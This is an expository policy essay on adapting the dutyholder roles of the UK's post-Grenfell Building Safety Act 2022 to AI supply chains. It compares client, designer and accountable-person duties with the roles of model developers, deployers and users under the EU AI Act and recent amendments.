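# Named dutyholders for AI: adapting the building safety law made after the Grenfell fire

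## The Grenfell fire, the law that followed it, and the AI supply chain

A dutyholder is a person or organisation that has a continuing duty under a statute because of its role, before any harm has occurred. English law relies on dutyholders to control the risk of fire and collapse in tall blocks of flats. The present scheme dates from a 2022 Act, passed after a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. Frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time) also involve many parties. One company trains the model, another builds a product on it, a third uses the product, and other people are affected by the result. Whether duties like those in the building law could settle who is responsible for what along that chain depends a good deal on what went wrong at Grenfell and which parts of the law respond to it.

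### The fire and the firms behind it

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block, mainly of council flats. On 14 June 2017 a fault in an electrical appliance started a fire on the fourth floor. Fires in tower blocks were not unusual, and the standing advice to residents of other flats was to stay put, because concrete floors and walls were expected to contain a fire where it began. Campbell, in *Compliance, Criminality, and Climate Change Policy in the Grenfell Tower Fire*, accepts that this advice had worked at Grenfell as it had elsewhere. It stopped working because a refurbishment between 2012 and 2016 in effect gave the building a new outer wall that could burn. The wall was made of aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that melts and then burns fiercely, over combustible insulation boards. The fire spread up, down and around the outside and into the flats. The coroner confirmed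 71 deaths, according to the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Building Safety Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), and a former resident died the following January, bringing the usual figure to 72. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The Inquiry publishes Phase 2 report* calls it the worst residential fire in the UK since the Second World War.

Introducing the Inquiry's final report in September 2024, its chairman, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, said that all the deaths were avoidable and named the organisations that had failed. The Tenant Management Organisation, the client for the refurbishment, manipulated the appointment of an architect to avoid an open tender and got the practice it wanted, Studio E. Studio E had never overclad a high-rise building and did not recognise that the panels and the insulation were combustible. Rydon, the principal contractor, did not know the properties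 of the materials, and nor did Harley, the specialist cladding subcontractor, which should have known them.

The client had also hired a fire engineering firm, Exova, to write a fire safety strategy. Exova produced three drafts, each of which left the external walls to a later version. Nobody asked Exova to finish the strategy or sent it details of the cladding, and Exova did not ask for them. Moore-Bick thought the failure to finish the strategy was probably critical, because a complete one should have shown that the wall did not comply with the official guidance.

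Moore-Bick said that when the Inquiry asked about the panels, "no one was prepared to accept responsibility for having chosen them". Everyone said that checking their suitability had been someone else's job. The prevailing view was that the panels must be all right because they had been used on other buildings without apparent trouble.

Some of the failures began earlier in the supply chain, and clearer roles on the project would not have prevented them, because an architect who knows exactly what the job requires can still act on a false test result. The Inquiry found that manufacturers had manipulated fire tests and set out to mislead buyers, and that two of the bodies certifying the products had not checked closely enough what they received.

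Campbell argues that the Inquiry panel was harsh on private companies and lenient on public bodies, although public bodies had failed in their own regulatory duties and had promoted the cladding of towers to meet energy-efficiency targets. The panel did name the government, the council, its building control department and the fire brigade among those responsible, so the disagreement is about degree. It still matters, because a scheme that names only private dutyholders does not cover a state that sets the wrong standard or encourages the wrong product.

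The firms at Grenfell had several legal duties tied to their roles. *Grenfell Tower Inquiry* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024) describes how the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007 placed health and safety duties on clients, designers and contractors, and defined "designer" widely enough to include anyone who modified a design. The 2015 version also required the principal designer to prepare a health and safety file and give it to the client at the end of the project. Those regulations dealt with risks arising from construction work, which is a narrower subject than the safety of everyone who lives in the building afterwards. Still, the law already included roles and a handover file before the fire, so anyone who proposes to fix AI by naming roles has to explain what the new law added.

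### Hackitt's diagnosis and the Act of 2022

Much of that explanation comes from Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer whom the government commissioned after the fire to review building regulations and fire safety. *Building a Safer Future* (Hackitt, 2018) came out six years before the Inquiry finished and examined the whole system rather than one tower. It found that responsibilities were unclear among those who commission, design, build and maintain buildings, and that the industry's fragmentation made this worse. Competence was patchy. Record keeping and control of changes were poor, so an owner might have no reliable account of what was in the walls. Authorities often did not pursue breaches, and the penalties were too small to deter anyone. A map of the old system in the review shows that enforcement powers ran out two years after the work was completed.

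Hackitt's remedy rests on a principle that British health and safety law adopted in the 1970s: those who create a risk should own and manage it. Hackitt cited the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations as proof that the principle works, because the review said they had changed behaviour across the industry. That praise is hard to reconcile with the Inquiry's record of the Grenfell refurbishment, to which those regulations applied. Both can be true if the regulations protected building workers but nobody had extended the same discipline to residents, which is roughly what Hackitt argued. Even so, the refurbishment is a reason not to expect too much from role-based duties on their own. Hackitt shared that caution, and described the recommendations as an integrated change and "not a shopping list".

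Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in April 2022. The official glossary to the *Building Safety Act 2022* (2022) describes dutyholders as key roles, held by individuals or organisations, with specific responsibilities at particular phases of a building's life. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities outlines the Act in six parts, the first of which is an overview. Part 2 creates a Building Safety Regulator. Part 3 governs design and construction. It makes the client, the principal designer and the principal contractor dutyholders, sets competence requirements, and introduces "gateways", points at which a project must pass a check before it continues. Part 4 covers occupied higher-risk buildings in England, which are those at least 18 metres or seven storeys high with at least two homes. The dutyholder for these buildings is the "accountable person", who must manage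 the risks and report on them in a safety case. A digital safety record, officially the "golden thread", covers both phases, and dutyholders must report dangerous occurrences. Part 5 covers remediation, redress and construction products, and Part 6 includes the liability of company officers.

Some in the industry doubt that any way of assigning roles can close the gaps between them. In *The Lessons of Grenfell*, the structural engineer Hanif Kara (2024) argues that the risk is greatest where design disciplines meet, because nobody there can fully coordinate the whole. He says that the architect lacks the technical knowledge to lead on fire and that the fire engineer will often not consider the detailing of the structure, and he leaves open who could oversee both. The new law can oblige somebody to coordinate, but that person may not be able to, and this problem is more acute with AI.

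### Duty before harm, liability after it

Discussions of AI often confuse a duty fixed by role with liability decided after harm. Both make somebody answerable, but the duty applies to a firm from the day it takes up the role. The accountable person for a tower has to assess its fire risks, and breaks the law by failing to do so even if there is never a fire. To enforce the duty, a regulator has to show who held the role and what they failed to do. Liability follows an injury, and a court has to establish who caused it, usually whether they were at fault, and how to divide the damages if several parties contributed.

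Working backwards from a disaster to the people responsible takes time. Detectives examined the roles of 15,000 individuals and 700 organisations and gathered 165 million electronic files, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met investigation into Grenfell Tower fire on track to submit all charging files*. They had submitted their full case files to prosecutors by 30 September 2026, more than nine years after the fire, according to The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reported that the files cover 54 people and 20 companies. The possible offences include corporate manslaughter and fraud, and prosecutors have promised charging decisions before the tenth anniversary in June 2027. Grenfell is an extreme case, since the criminal investigation ran alongside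 a public inquiry that took seven years. Civil claims can also move faster. But a company that changes its product every few weeks has little immediate reason to fear a verdict that may be ten years away.

A regulator might still want liability too. A fixed duty compensates nobody, and it covers only the roles and failures its drafters anticipated. Liability can reach a party who held no listed role, and it lets an injured person bring a claim whatever the regulator's priorities. The 2022 Act contains both duties and liability. Section 101 makes it an offence to contravene a duty in a way that creates a risk of death or serious injury, even if nobody is harmed. Sections 130 to 132 provide for building liability orders, and sections 147 to 151 provide for liability relating to construction products, including past defaults over cladding.

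Regulation and liability also affect each other, sometimes badly. Moore-Bick and colleagues explain that, under the Building Act 1984, departing from the official guidance does not in itself make anyone liable, but the other side can cite the departure in court as "tending to establish liability". A defendant can likewise cite compliance in its favour. The Grenfell panels met the guidance's requirement for the surface of a wall but had a highly combustible core. If an AI regulator wrote its duties that narrowly, firms could comply to the letter and then cite their compliance when sued.

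### Who is in the AI chain

An invented case illustrates the AI supply chain. Developer A trains a frontier model. Software firm B builds an agent on that model to handle insurance claims. An agent is a system that works out the steps towards a goal and carries them out itself. Insurer C uses the agent on its customers' claims, and the agent wrongly refuses a valid claim from claimant D.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same four positions as developer, deployer, user and recipient. A, the developer, controls the model's training and basic design and knows its limitations and the ways it is known to fail, but does not know how anyone will use it. B, the deployer, adapts the model to a particular job, and so controls much of what makes the agent a claims handler rather than a general chatbot. Deployers are often smaller and less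 technically capable than developers, which is a concern because their adaptations reach the settings where harm occurs. C, the user, understands the work best, including what the policies cover, who the customers are and how a wrong refusal affects them. C controls whether to use the agent at all and for which claims, but may not know about weaknesses that A or B discovered months earlier. D, the recipient or affected person, had no part in producing the decision.

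Real chains can be longer, with several deployers working in sequence or side by side, usually on a cloud provider's infrastructure. With ordinary software, C would choose a process for the program to follow. When C uses an agent instead, the human user keeps what Reed and colleagues call "goal autonomy" and the system has "solution autonomy". C asks for the claim to be handled properly, but no person at C selects the steps that lead from that request to a refusal. On Reed and colleagues' account, no single party has a complete picture of the chain. The parties resemble Studio E, Rydon, Harley and Exova in this, but any of the Grenfell firms could have found out that polyethylene burns, whereas A, B and C may all look carefully and still fail to predict what the agent will do with D's claim.

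The main statute in the field, the European Union's AI Act, uses "deployer" differently. This 2024 regulation, which applies across industries, calls the developer of an AI system its "provider" and the organisation that uses the system its "deployer". Reed and colleagues call this unhelpful and keep "deployer" for the firm in the middle, because they think those who modify a model for a narrower purpose need their own name. Their choice matches ordinary usage. For the invented case, the terms translate as follows.

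| Party | Ordinary term | Usual term in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A, which trains the model | Developer | Provider of the model |
| B, which builds the agent | Deployer | Provider, or downstream provider |
| C, which uses the agent in its business | User | Deployer |

A sentence such as "the deployer must monitor the system" therefore gives the duty to B under the ordinary meaning of "deployer" and to C under the Act's meaning. A compliance team at B that reads the Act with the ordinary meaning in mind could take on C's duties and miss its own.

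### A tower and a model

The comparison is stronger than it first looks. Grenfell Tower dated from 1974, and the danger came some forty years later, from firms that altered a building they had not built. B is in much the same position with A's model. Hackitt described high-rise buildings as complex systems in which the actions of many different people can compromise the whole, and that description also fits AI systems.

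A model differs from a tower in how widely it can be distributed and how quickly it can change. A tower has one address and an owner, an inspector can walk round it, and it cannot be reclad overnight. A model is a file of numbers that A can serve to thousands of firms like B at the same time. If A releases it as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, strangers can run and alter it without A's knowledge. Even a model that A keeps on its own servers may soon change. B's customers use a particular version, meaning one fixed set of weights together with the instructions, filters and tools that shape its behaviour, and A may replace its part of that version within weeks while B's own code stays the same. A building safety duty attaches to a building, but it is much less clear whether an AI duty should attach to A's weights, to B's agent, or to the agent as C has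 set it up. Each choice makes a different firm primarily responsible.

The hazards also differ. The glossary to the *Building Safety Act 2022* limits "building safety risks" to the spread of fire, structural failure and anything else that regulations prescribe. This list is short, so a dutyholder knows what to look for. No comparable list exists for a general-purpose model, which may refuse a valid insurance claim in one product and write insecure code in another. The people at risk also differ, since those in a tower are mostly its residents, whereas A will never hear of D.

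The model may be more like the cladding panel than the tower. A manufacturer sells the same panel for many buildings, and the firms that fix it to a wall may not understand its properties. Hundreds of other buildings were found to have cladding systems similar to Grenfell's. On that reading, B's agent, or C's installation of it, is the building, and A is closer to the manufacturer than to the architect. This makes the law harder to copy as it stands, because its main dutyholders are the people who commission, design, build and run buildings. Hackitt's review dealt with construction products under a separate regime, and conceded that their oversight was one of the areas that remained complex.

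## Which roles the building law creates, and who could hold them for an AI model

Under English building law, a firm takes on a role only by commissioning building work, being appointed by a client, doing or controlling some of the work, or owning or having to repair part of the building. An AI version of the law would need its own rules for who holds each role. Copying the job titles alone would not bind developer A to anything, because insurer C never appoints A and may never have dealt with it.

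### Client, designers and contractors

*The Building Regulations etc. (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2023* set out the roles for design and construction and cover nearly all building work in England, not only work on towers. RIBA, the architects' professional body, points out that the roles follow those in the older Construction (Design and Management) Regulations, and that a client can certify that one firm fills the matching role under both sets of regulations.

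A client is anyone "for whom a project is carried out", so commissioning the work is enough to make someone a client. The client must arrange for somebody to plan, manage and monitor the project, allow enough time and resources, and give designers and contractors any relevant information it has or could reasonably get. Several clients can agree in writing that one of them will act as the client, but the others must still share information and cooperate.

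Designers and contractors acquire their roles by doing the work as a business. A designer is a firm that designs building work or instructs someone under its control to do so, and "design" includes specifying products and materials. A firm that specifies a cladding panel is therefore a designer, whatever its contract calls it. A contractor carries out, manages or controls building work. Contractors must ensure that their own work complies with building regulations, which is a stricter duty than the designers' duty to take all reasonable steps to produce a design that would comply if built. An AI duty would probably have to use the designers' standard, since A cannot guarantee what its model will do with D's claim.

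If more than one contractor is likely to work on the project, the client must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor in writing. The principal designer must have control over the design work, and the principal contractor over the building work. Each must coordinate everyone involved in that work and take all reasonable steps to see that they cooperate and comply. For higher-risk building work, the client must make both appointments before applying to the regulator for approval.

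Until a client appoints a principal designer and a principal contractor, it must perform their duties itself. If there is only one contractor, that firm is automatically the principal contractor, and a sole designer takes on the principal designer's duties. These rules rarely leave a role empty, although there seems to be no fallback when a job has one contractor and several designers who cannot agree on a lead. Even after making the appointments, the client must keep its own arrangements under review throughout the project.

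Everyone who does design or building work must cooperate with the others as far as compliance requires. A firm that does only part of the job must also consider other work that directly relates to its own, and report any concerns to the relevant principal. Under the present rules, both Exova, the fire engineer at Grenfell, and the firms that never sent it details of the cladding would have faced questions about whether they had met these duties.

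### The accountable person

Once people live in a higher-risk building, the main role is the accountable person, which depends on property rights. Under section 72 of the *Building Safety Act 2022*, this is whoever holds the legal estate in the common parts, or whoever has to repair them under a lease or a statute without owning any of the building. The common parts are the structure and exterior, plus anything residents share, such as stairs and lifts. An owner avoids the role only if another party has taken over the whole duty to repair that owner's common parts.

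The accountable person is usually the freeholder. Where several firms qualify, the one that owns or must repair the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities gives the example of a freeholder that maintains the outside of a block while a long leaseholder maintains the corridors and other shared areas inside. Both are accountable persons, and the freeholder is the principal. Each manages the risks in its own part, and the freeholder also registers the building, prepares the safety case report and runs the complaints procedure for the whole block. Accountable persons must cooperate with one another and with any shop or restaurant on the premises that has separate duties under fire safety law.

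An accountable person who hires a managing agent to do the work remains accountable, according to the government's guidance, *Safety in high-rise residential buildings* (2023). *Building Safety Act management obligations and managing agents*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, also warns owners that they cannot delegate ultimate responsibility. This would matter to C, which might otherwise assume that buying B's agent had moved the duty to B.

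### How easy the owner is to find

Kennedys' *The Building Safety Act 2022*, another law firm's guide, explains that every occupied higher-risk building must have at least one clearly identifiable accountable person. In practice, that person has been hard to identify. For *Insight into Accountable Persons* (2023), which the Health and Safety Executive commissioned while it was setting up the new regulator, researchers interviewed 46 organisations that own or manage buildings. Only about a quarter understood that the principal accountable person is the primary role and that other accountable persons exist only where organisations share responsibility. Many thought that "person" meant an individual, and some expected their managing agent to take the role. Some of this confusion was unfamiliarity, because the interviews took place before registration opened in April 2023, but even organisations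 that understood the roles found them difficult to assign where a building had a complicated set of leases.

At Canary Riverside, an east London estate with five higher-risk buildings, a tribunal had appointed a manager to run the buildings in the landlord's place. The cladding needed substantial repairs, so the manager began preparing for them and applied to the Building Safety Fund for the money. Estates Gazette's *Another BSA question answered* reports that the fund refused because it did not regard the manager as an accountable person. The Upper Tribunal agreed in 2024 that a manager of this kind is not an accountable person, according to Keating Chambers' *Building Safety Act A to Z* (2025).

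The First-tier Tribunal's *Globe View House decision* (2025) concerned a London block of 86 homes where the leaseholders had formed a company to take over the management. Clarion, a housing association that leased 27 of the flats, was registered as an accountable person and argued that it should not be. The judge agreed, because Clarion's lease gave it a right to repair shared pipes and cables but no duty to do so. A clause requiring Clarion to help arrange repairs if the manager became insolvent did not count either, because the duty has to be "present and extant". The leaseholders' company warned that if it ever lost the right to manage, safety duties would fall at short notice on parties that had taken no part in earlier safety decisions. The judge saw the practical appeal of sharing accountability in advance but found no basis for it in the statute.

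Clarion applied in January 2025 and got its answer in July. It might not have got one, because a firm that somebody has wrongly registered has no clear right to apply under the Act. CMS's *“Present, extant repairing obligation” required* calls this a serious drafting flaw. The question could still be answered because every building has an owner, the repairing duties are in written leases, and the regulator can ask the tribunal to name a principal accountable person if nobody admits to being one. This is less helpful than having an owner whom everyone can identify at once, but AI has nothing like it yet.

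### What passes at completion

When building work finishes, the client must hand over the building's safety information to the accountable person. Under *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* (2023), the accountable person must then confirm in a notice that it can access the information and that there is enough to "understand, operate and maintain the building". The notice makes it harder for the accountable person to claim later that it was not given the information.

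Similar rules apply when someone leaves a role partway through. An outgoing principal designer or principal contractor has 28 days to give the client a document explaining the arrangements it made, and its replacement must review them. An accountable person who gives up the role must pass its safety information to its successor, as the government's guidance *Safety case for a high-rise residential building* explains. Failing to hand over what the regulations require is a criminal offence.

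Only future duties pass in this way. A designer who broke the rules during the project is still responsible for that breach after the residents move in. If the owner of an occupied tower refurbishes it, both sets of roles apply at once. The accountable person continues to manage the building while a client, designers and contractors alter it. A hosted model, meaning one that A runs on its own servers, would be in that position most of the time, because B's customers are using it while A prepares the next change.

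If B had to sign the accountable person's notice for A's model, it could truthfully confirm that it had enough information to operate the model. B would probably be overstating its ability if it also confirmed that it could understand and maintain the model, and even A's own engineers might hesitate to say they understand it.

### Residents

Residents have duties too, though very limited ones. The government's guide *Residents and owners of residential units* applies them to tenants and leaseholders over 16, and to owners who live elsewhere. They must not create a significant risk of fire or structural failure, must not interfere with safety equipment in the common parts, and must give the accountable person information that it reasonably needs. They are not expected to inspect the wall or find out what is in it. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities gives the example of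 a resident who stores belongings in front of a fire exit. The accountable person can send that resident a notice and, if the resident ignores it, ask the county court for an order. The accountable person can also ask to enter a flat on at least 48 hours' notice, but needs a court order if the resident refuses.

### The roles applied to AI

The table matches these roles to the claims-handling case. It includes the business premises in a mixed-use block because C is more like a shop in the block than a family living there.

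| Building role | Who holds it for a building | Possible holder for AI | What that holder controls | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Whoever commissions the project | A for the model, B for the agent, C if it orders a custom agent | Purpose, budget and timetable of its own project | B and C buy access to a finished model and have no say in how A made it |
| Designer | A business that designs part of the work or specifies a product | A; also B when it selects A's model and writes its instructions | Training methods and data (A); instructions, tools and filters (B) | Nobody can read the model's behaviour off its design |
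| Principal designer | The designer whom the client appoints to coordinate the design | A for the model, B for the agent | The design of its own layer | B has no authority over A |
| Contractor and principal contractor | The firms that build, and the one that controls the building work | A when it trains the model, B when it assembles the agent | Training, assembly and testing | One company usually designs and builds, so no separate builder is there to question the design |
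| Accountable person | Whoever owns or must repair the common parts | A for a hosted model, B for the agent in service | Power to correct, restrict or withdraw its own layer | There may be no duty to repair in any contract |
| Principal accountable person | The accountable person for the structure and exterior | A or B | The model (A) or the product around it (B) | A does not know the uses, and B cannot repair the model |
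| Shop or other business in the block | The firm with fire safety duties for those premises | C | Which claims the agent handles, and what staff check | D, who bears the harm, is outside the premises |
| Resident | Anyone over 16 who lives in or owns a flat | A private user | Their own use | The supplier may not know who they are |

When A develops a model for its own use, it holds all the construction roles, since it commissions, designs and builds the model. The building regulations allow a client to be a designer and a contractor as well. If B then starts a second project that builds on the model, B is the client and A is closer to a supplier. A manufacturer that sells a standard panel to any buyer is probably not designing any particular building, and A could argue by the same reasoning that it has no role in B's project. An AI statute would therefore have to give A a role of its own.

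A looks quite like a freeholder if it hosts the model, because it owns the weights that all its customers share and it alone can repair them. B resembles the long leaseholder that looks after the corridors. On that reading both are accountable persons and A is the principal. But section 72 relies on ownership and repairing duties that property law had already created. A's contract with B may contain no duty to fix anything, and *Globe View House* shows that a mere right to repair counts for little. A legislature could borrow the Act's fallback, under which the owner is accountable unless someone else has taken over the repairs. Whoever can alter or withdraw the weights in service would then hold the duty until another firm took it on in writing. The legislature would also need a rule for a developer that goes out of business, or B might inherit the duties at short notice in the way the leaseholders'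 company described. The fallback does not work for open-weight models, because A can neither repair nor recall the copies that other people run.

### Duties for private users

Suppose a private person uses an agent from B to manage household bills. The residents' duties translate fairly easily. The user would have to avoid creating serious risks for others, leave the safeguards on, and answer reasonable questions when something goes wrong. B could put most of these duties in its terms of service, and it can suspend an account without applying to a county court.

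Two things limit how far this could go. The first is that B may not know who its users are. Landlords have the same problem. Some organisations in HSE's research held contact details for their leaseholders but nothing on the tenants renting from them. The second is privacy. The closest equivalent to entering a flat is reading someone's conversations, which A or B may be technically able to do at any time. The building law gives landlords a power of entry they would otherwise lack, but requires them to go through a court. For AI, the court or some substitute for it would matter more than the power of entry.

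Every duty beyond the residents' duties should probably move to a business, following the building regulations' rule for householders. When the client is a householder, the client's duties to plan and manage the project pass to the contractor, or to one of the principals if there are several contractors. If the householder does not appoint the principals, the firms in control of the design and the construction automatically become the principals. The householder still has to share information and cooperate. Under the same rule, B rather than its customer would have to plan for the household agent's safety. The rule does not help with someone who downloads a model and removes its filters at home, because no professional is there to take over the duties.

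C needs more duties than residents have, because it is a business, it decides which claims the agent sees, and it can employ people to check the refusals. A resident who blocks a fire exit is also at risk from the fire, whereas C saves money when its agent wrongly refuses D.

### Three ways to assign the lead

A legislature could arrange these roles in at least three ways. It could make A the lead dutyholder for the model's whole life, pass the lead from A to B at release, or give each firm duties for its own layer and oblige them all to cooperate. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, offers a framework for choosing. It is a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and it proposes four principles:

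- transparency, or what information each firm can provide to the others;
- incentivisation, or who has the best reasons to deal with a risk and how a regulator can strengthen them;
- efficacy, or who is best placed to act;
- accountability, or what contracts can assign and where they fall short.

The paper dates from June 2023, before businesses made much use of agents. Its "deployer" is the company that uses a system, which here could be B or C. Its account of who controls what is less dated. Brown sets out seven types of supply chain, from a system that one company builds for itself to one in which a developer sells code and the buyer trains a model with it. The developer's control over the resulting system varies so much that a single allocation of duties is unlikely to suit all seven.

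#### The developer leads throughout

The case for keeping A, the developer, in the lead is strongest when B reaches a hosted model through an API, a connection by which one program sends requests to another. Only the developer controls the training data and architecture, so only it can change the model. It can also prohibit certain uses and monitor what its customers do. Brown concludes that a regulator applying the efficacy principle could put the main responsibility on the developer. An error in a general-purpose model can affect every product that relies on it, and one repair by A would reach them all. B may be a small firm with no power to negotiate A's contract. In an open letter that Brown cites, European civil society groups argued that shifting all the obligations downstream "would make these systems less safe".

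But A would then be answerable for insurance claims without knowing C's policies or D's circumstances. Brown accepts that the wide range of uses makes it harder for a developer to understand and reduce the risks. A might ban claims handling altogether, or demand so much information that it ended up supervising thousands of businesses. A may also be outside the regulator's jurisdiction, which is a problem if no other firm has a serious duty.

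Brown also draws on *MacPherson v Buick*, a 1916 case in which a New York court held that Buick could not sell a car without "ordinary and simple tests" of its component parts. The buyer and the dealer had no real insight into how Buick made the car. This is a good argument for putting duties on the firm that knows most, but that firm may not be A, since B assembles the agent as Buick assembled the car. The comparison fails on testing, though, because B has no ordinary and simple test for whether a frontier model is sound.

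#### The lead passes at release

Transferring the lead role from A to B follows the building law's handover from client to accountable person. There is one lead at any time, and B would have a reason to refuse the model until A supplied enough information. B is also closer to where harm occurs. The same civil society groups thought downstream companies were best placed to handle human oversight, logging and extra testing for a particular use. The case for a transfer is strongest when B takes a copy of the model and trains it further on its own data, because A then knows less about the result and has less control over it.

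The case for handing the lead from A to B is weak for a hosted model. A building client leaves when the work is done, but A would keep the only means of repair after the handover and could change the model the following week. One release would also create thousands of leads, all with a duty to deal with the same fault in the weights but unable to correct it. If B is small, it may have to sign for A's information whatever its quality, which would let A, the stronger party, get rid of its responsibilities.

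#### Each layer has its own duties

With layered duties, A answers for the model, B for the agent and C for how it uses the agent. This fits what each firm controls and Brown's point that firms in a supply chain have different but overlapping obligations. Information would have to travel in both directions. Brown cites a proposal from Stanford researchers that developers should notify everyone downstream when they update or withdraw a model, and that those using it should be able to report failures publicly. Brown notes that it is difficult to track all the users when people can download a model without telling its developer.

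The danger is that everyone cooperates but nobody takes charge. Brown describes interviews with 27 AI practitioners who readily acknowledged harms but regarded them as "another person's job to address". Moore-Bick heard similar evidence about the Grenfell panels. For this reason, the building law gives each accountable person a part of the building and puts a principal accountable person over the whole, rather than relying on cooperation alone.

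B is the natural lead for the claims agent because it chose the model and knows what the product is for. It would still be a weaker lead than a principal designer, who coordinates firms working on the same client's project, because B is one of A's thousands of customers and cannot give A instructions. The statute would therefore have to require A directly to warn B of changes and known faults, and prevent any contract from removing that duty. With that addition, layered duties look like the best of the three options for hosted models, and B's share of the duties should grow if it retrains the model. The roles in the claims case would then be as follows.

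| Design | A, which trains the model | B, which builds the agent | C, which uses it on claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer leads throughout | Lead for the model and all its uses, including claims | Follows A's conditions and reports to A | Follows A's conditions and reports problems |
| Lead passes at release | Lead until release, then supplies information | Lead from release, even for faults in the model | Uses the agent as B instructs and reports problems |
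| Each layer has its own duties | Tests and corrects the model, warns B of changes | Lead for the agent; tests it on claims and passes on warnings | Chooses suitable claims, checks refusals, reports errors to B |

Suppose A updates the model and the agent starts to apply a policy exclusion too broadly, so it refuses D. If A leads throughout, the regulator has to ask why A did not test its update on an insurance policy that A had never seen. If the lead has passed to B, the regulator has to pursue B over a change that B did not make and may not have known about. With layered duties, the regulator can ask A whether it gave notice of the update, B whether it tested the agent again, and C whether it noticed that refusals had gone up, without first deciding which firm caused D's loss.

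## How present law divides duties between developers, deployers and users of AI

The European Union's AI Act already gives separate duties to the firm that trains a model, the firm that builds a system on it and the business that uses the system. It can also transfer duties to a firm that later changes the system. Most of its requirements for builders and users do not apply yet. In the United States, three states have passed laws on frontier models, aimed at developers. Britain has no general AI statute, but its 2024 Act on self-driving vehicles is closer to the building law than anything the EU or the American states have written for AI in general.

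### The roles in the EU AI Act

A company becomes a "provider" under the Act through its own conduct, without anyone having to appoint it. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* covers anyone that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. Developer A therefore cannot use the fact that insurer C has never dealt with it to argue that it has no role.

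As the provider of a model, A must explain the model's capabilities and limitations to firms like B, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A has more duties if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a computation. For such a model, A must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A free and open-source licence can excuse a developer from informing firms like B, unless the model poses systemic risk.

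A developer outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there before it supplies the model. This partly addresses the concern that the developer may be beyond the regulator's jurisdiction, but the representative can only answer letters and produce documents, and cannot correct the model. For AI systems, the Act also places duties on the importer, an EU firm that brings in a system carrying a foreign company's name. The importer must check that the provider has done the required assessment and paperwork.

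B and C have most of their duties only if the system is "high-risk". A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, education and law enforcement. Article 16 gives the provider of a high-risk system a long list of duties, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. B would need a quality management system, an assessment before sale, an entry in an EU register and a way to correct faults.

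C, which the Act calls the deployer, would have to follow B's instructions and monitor the system. *Article 26*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, also requires C to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". If C has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, C must stop using it and warn B and the authorities. For the purposes listed in Annex III, C must also tell people like D that it is using AI to make or help make decisions about them.

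But the claims agent is probably not high-risk. The insurance entry in Annex III covers assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but does not mention claims. If so, B and C would have none of these duties when the agent refuses D's claim, however badly the agent was built. A regulator can measure a tower to tell whether it is higher-risk, but the purpose of a general agent depends on what B wrote in its instructions and how C's staff use it.

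The Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely private purposes, so it has no counterpart to the duties of residents in a tower.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The regulation postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply six days later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The postponed rules include Articles 16 and 26, as well as Article 25, which sets out when a firm takes over a provider's duties.

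| Role in the Act | Holder in the claims case | Main duties | Do they apply now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | A | Inform B; copyright policy; summary of training content; reduce systemic risks if the model poses them | Yes, since August 2025; models on the market before then have until August 2027 |
| Authorised representative for a model | A's representative, if A is outside the EU | Deal with the regulator for A | Yes |
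| Provider of a high-risk system | B, if the purpose is listed | Assess the system before sale, register it, correct faults | No |
| Importer | An EU firm that brings in B's agent, if B is outside the EU | Check that B has done its part | No |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | C, if the purpose is listed | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor, report risks | No |
| Provider or deployer of certain systems that talk to people or generate content | B or C | Disclose that people are dealing with AI or with artificial content | Yes, since August 2026 |

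FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, has warned its members that the postponement does not cover the disclosure duties in the last row. So for now, the Act's enforceable duties fall mostly on A. B also has a reason to start selling before December 2027, because the Omnibus exempts high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date from the new rules until their design changes significantly. The building safety law gives accountable persons no such exemption for old towers.

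The Omnibus also added a prohibition that divides responsibility between roles unusually clearly. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system intended for this purpose. It also does so by supplying a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such images, if it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. A business using the system breaks the ban only if it uses the system for that purpose, so it is not in breach if an image is generated by accident, even where the provider's safeguards were inadequate.

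So the provider is responsible for the safeguards and the user for the purpose, which is roughly what each controls. A rule like this is easier to write for one named harm than for wrong decisions about insurance.

### How a provider's duties move

Under Article 25, a firm can take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system in three ways: by putting its own name on the system, making a "substantial modification" to it, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*, as amended). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the assessed purpose.

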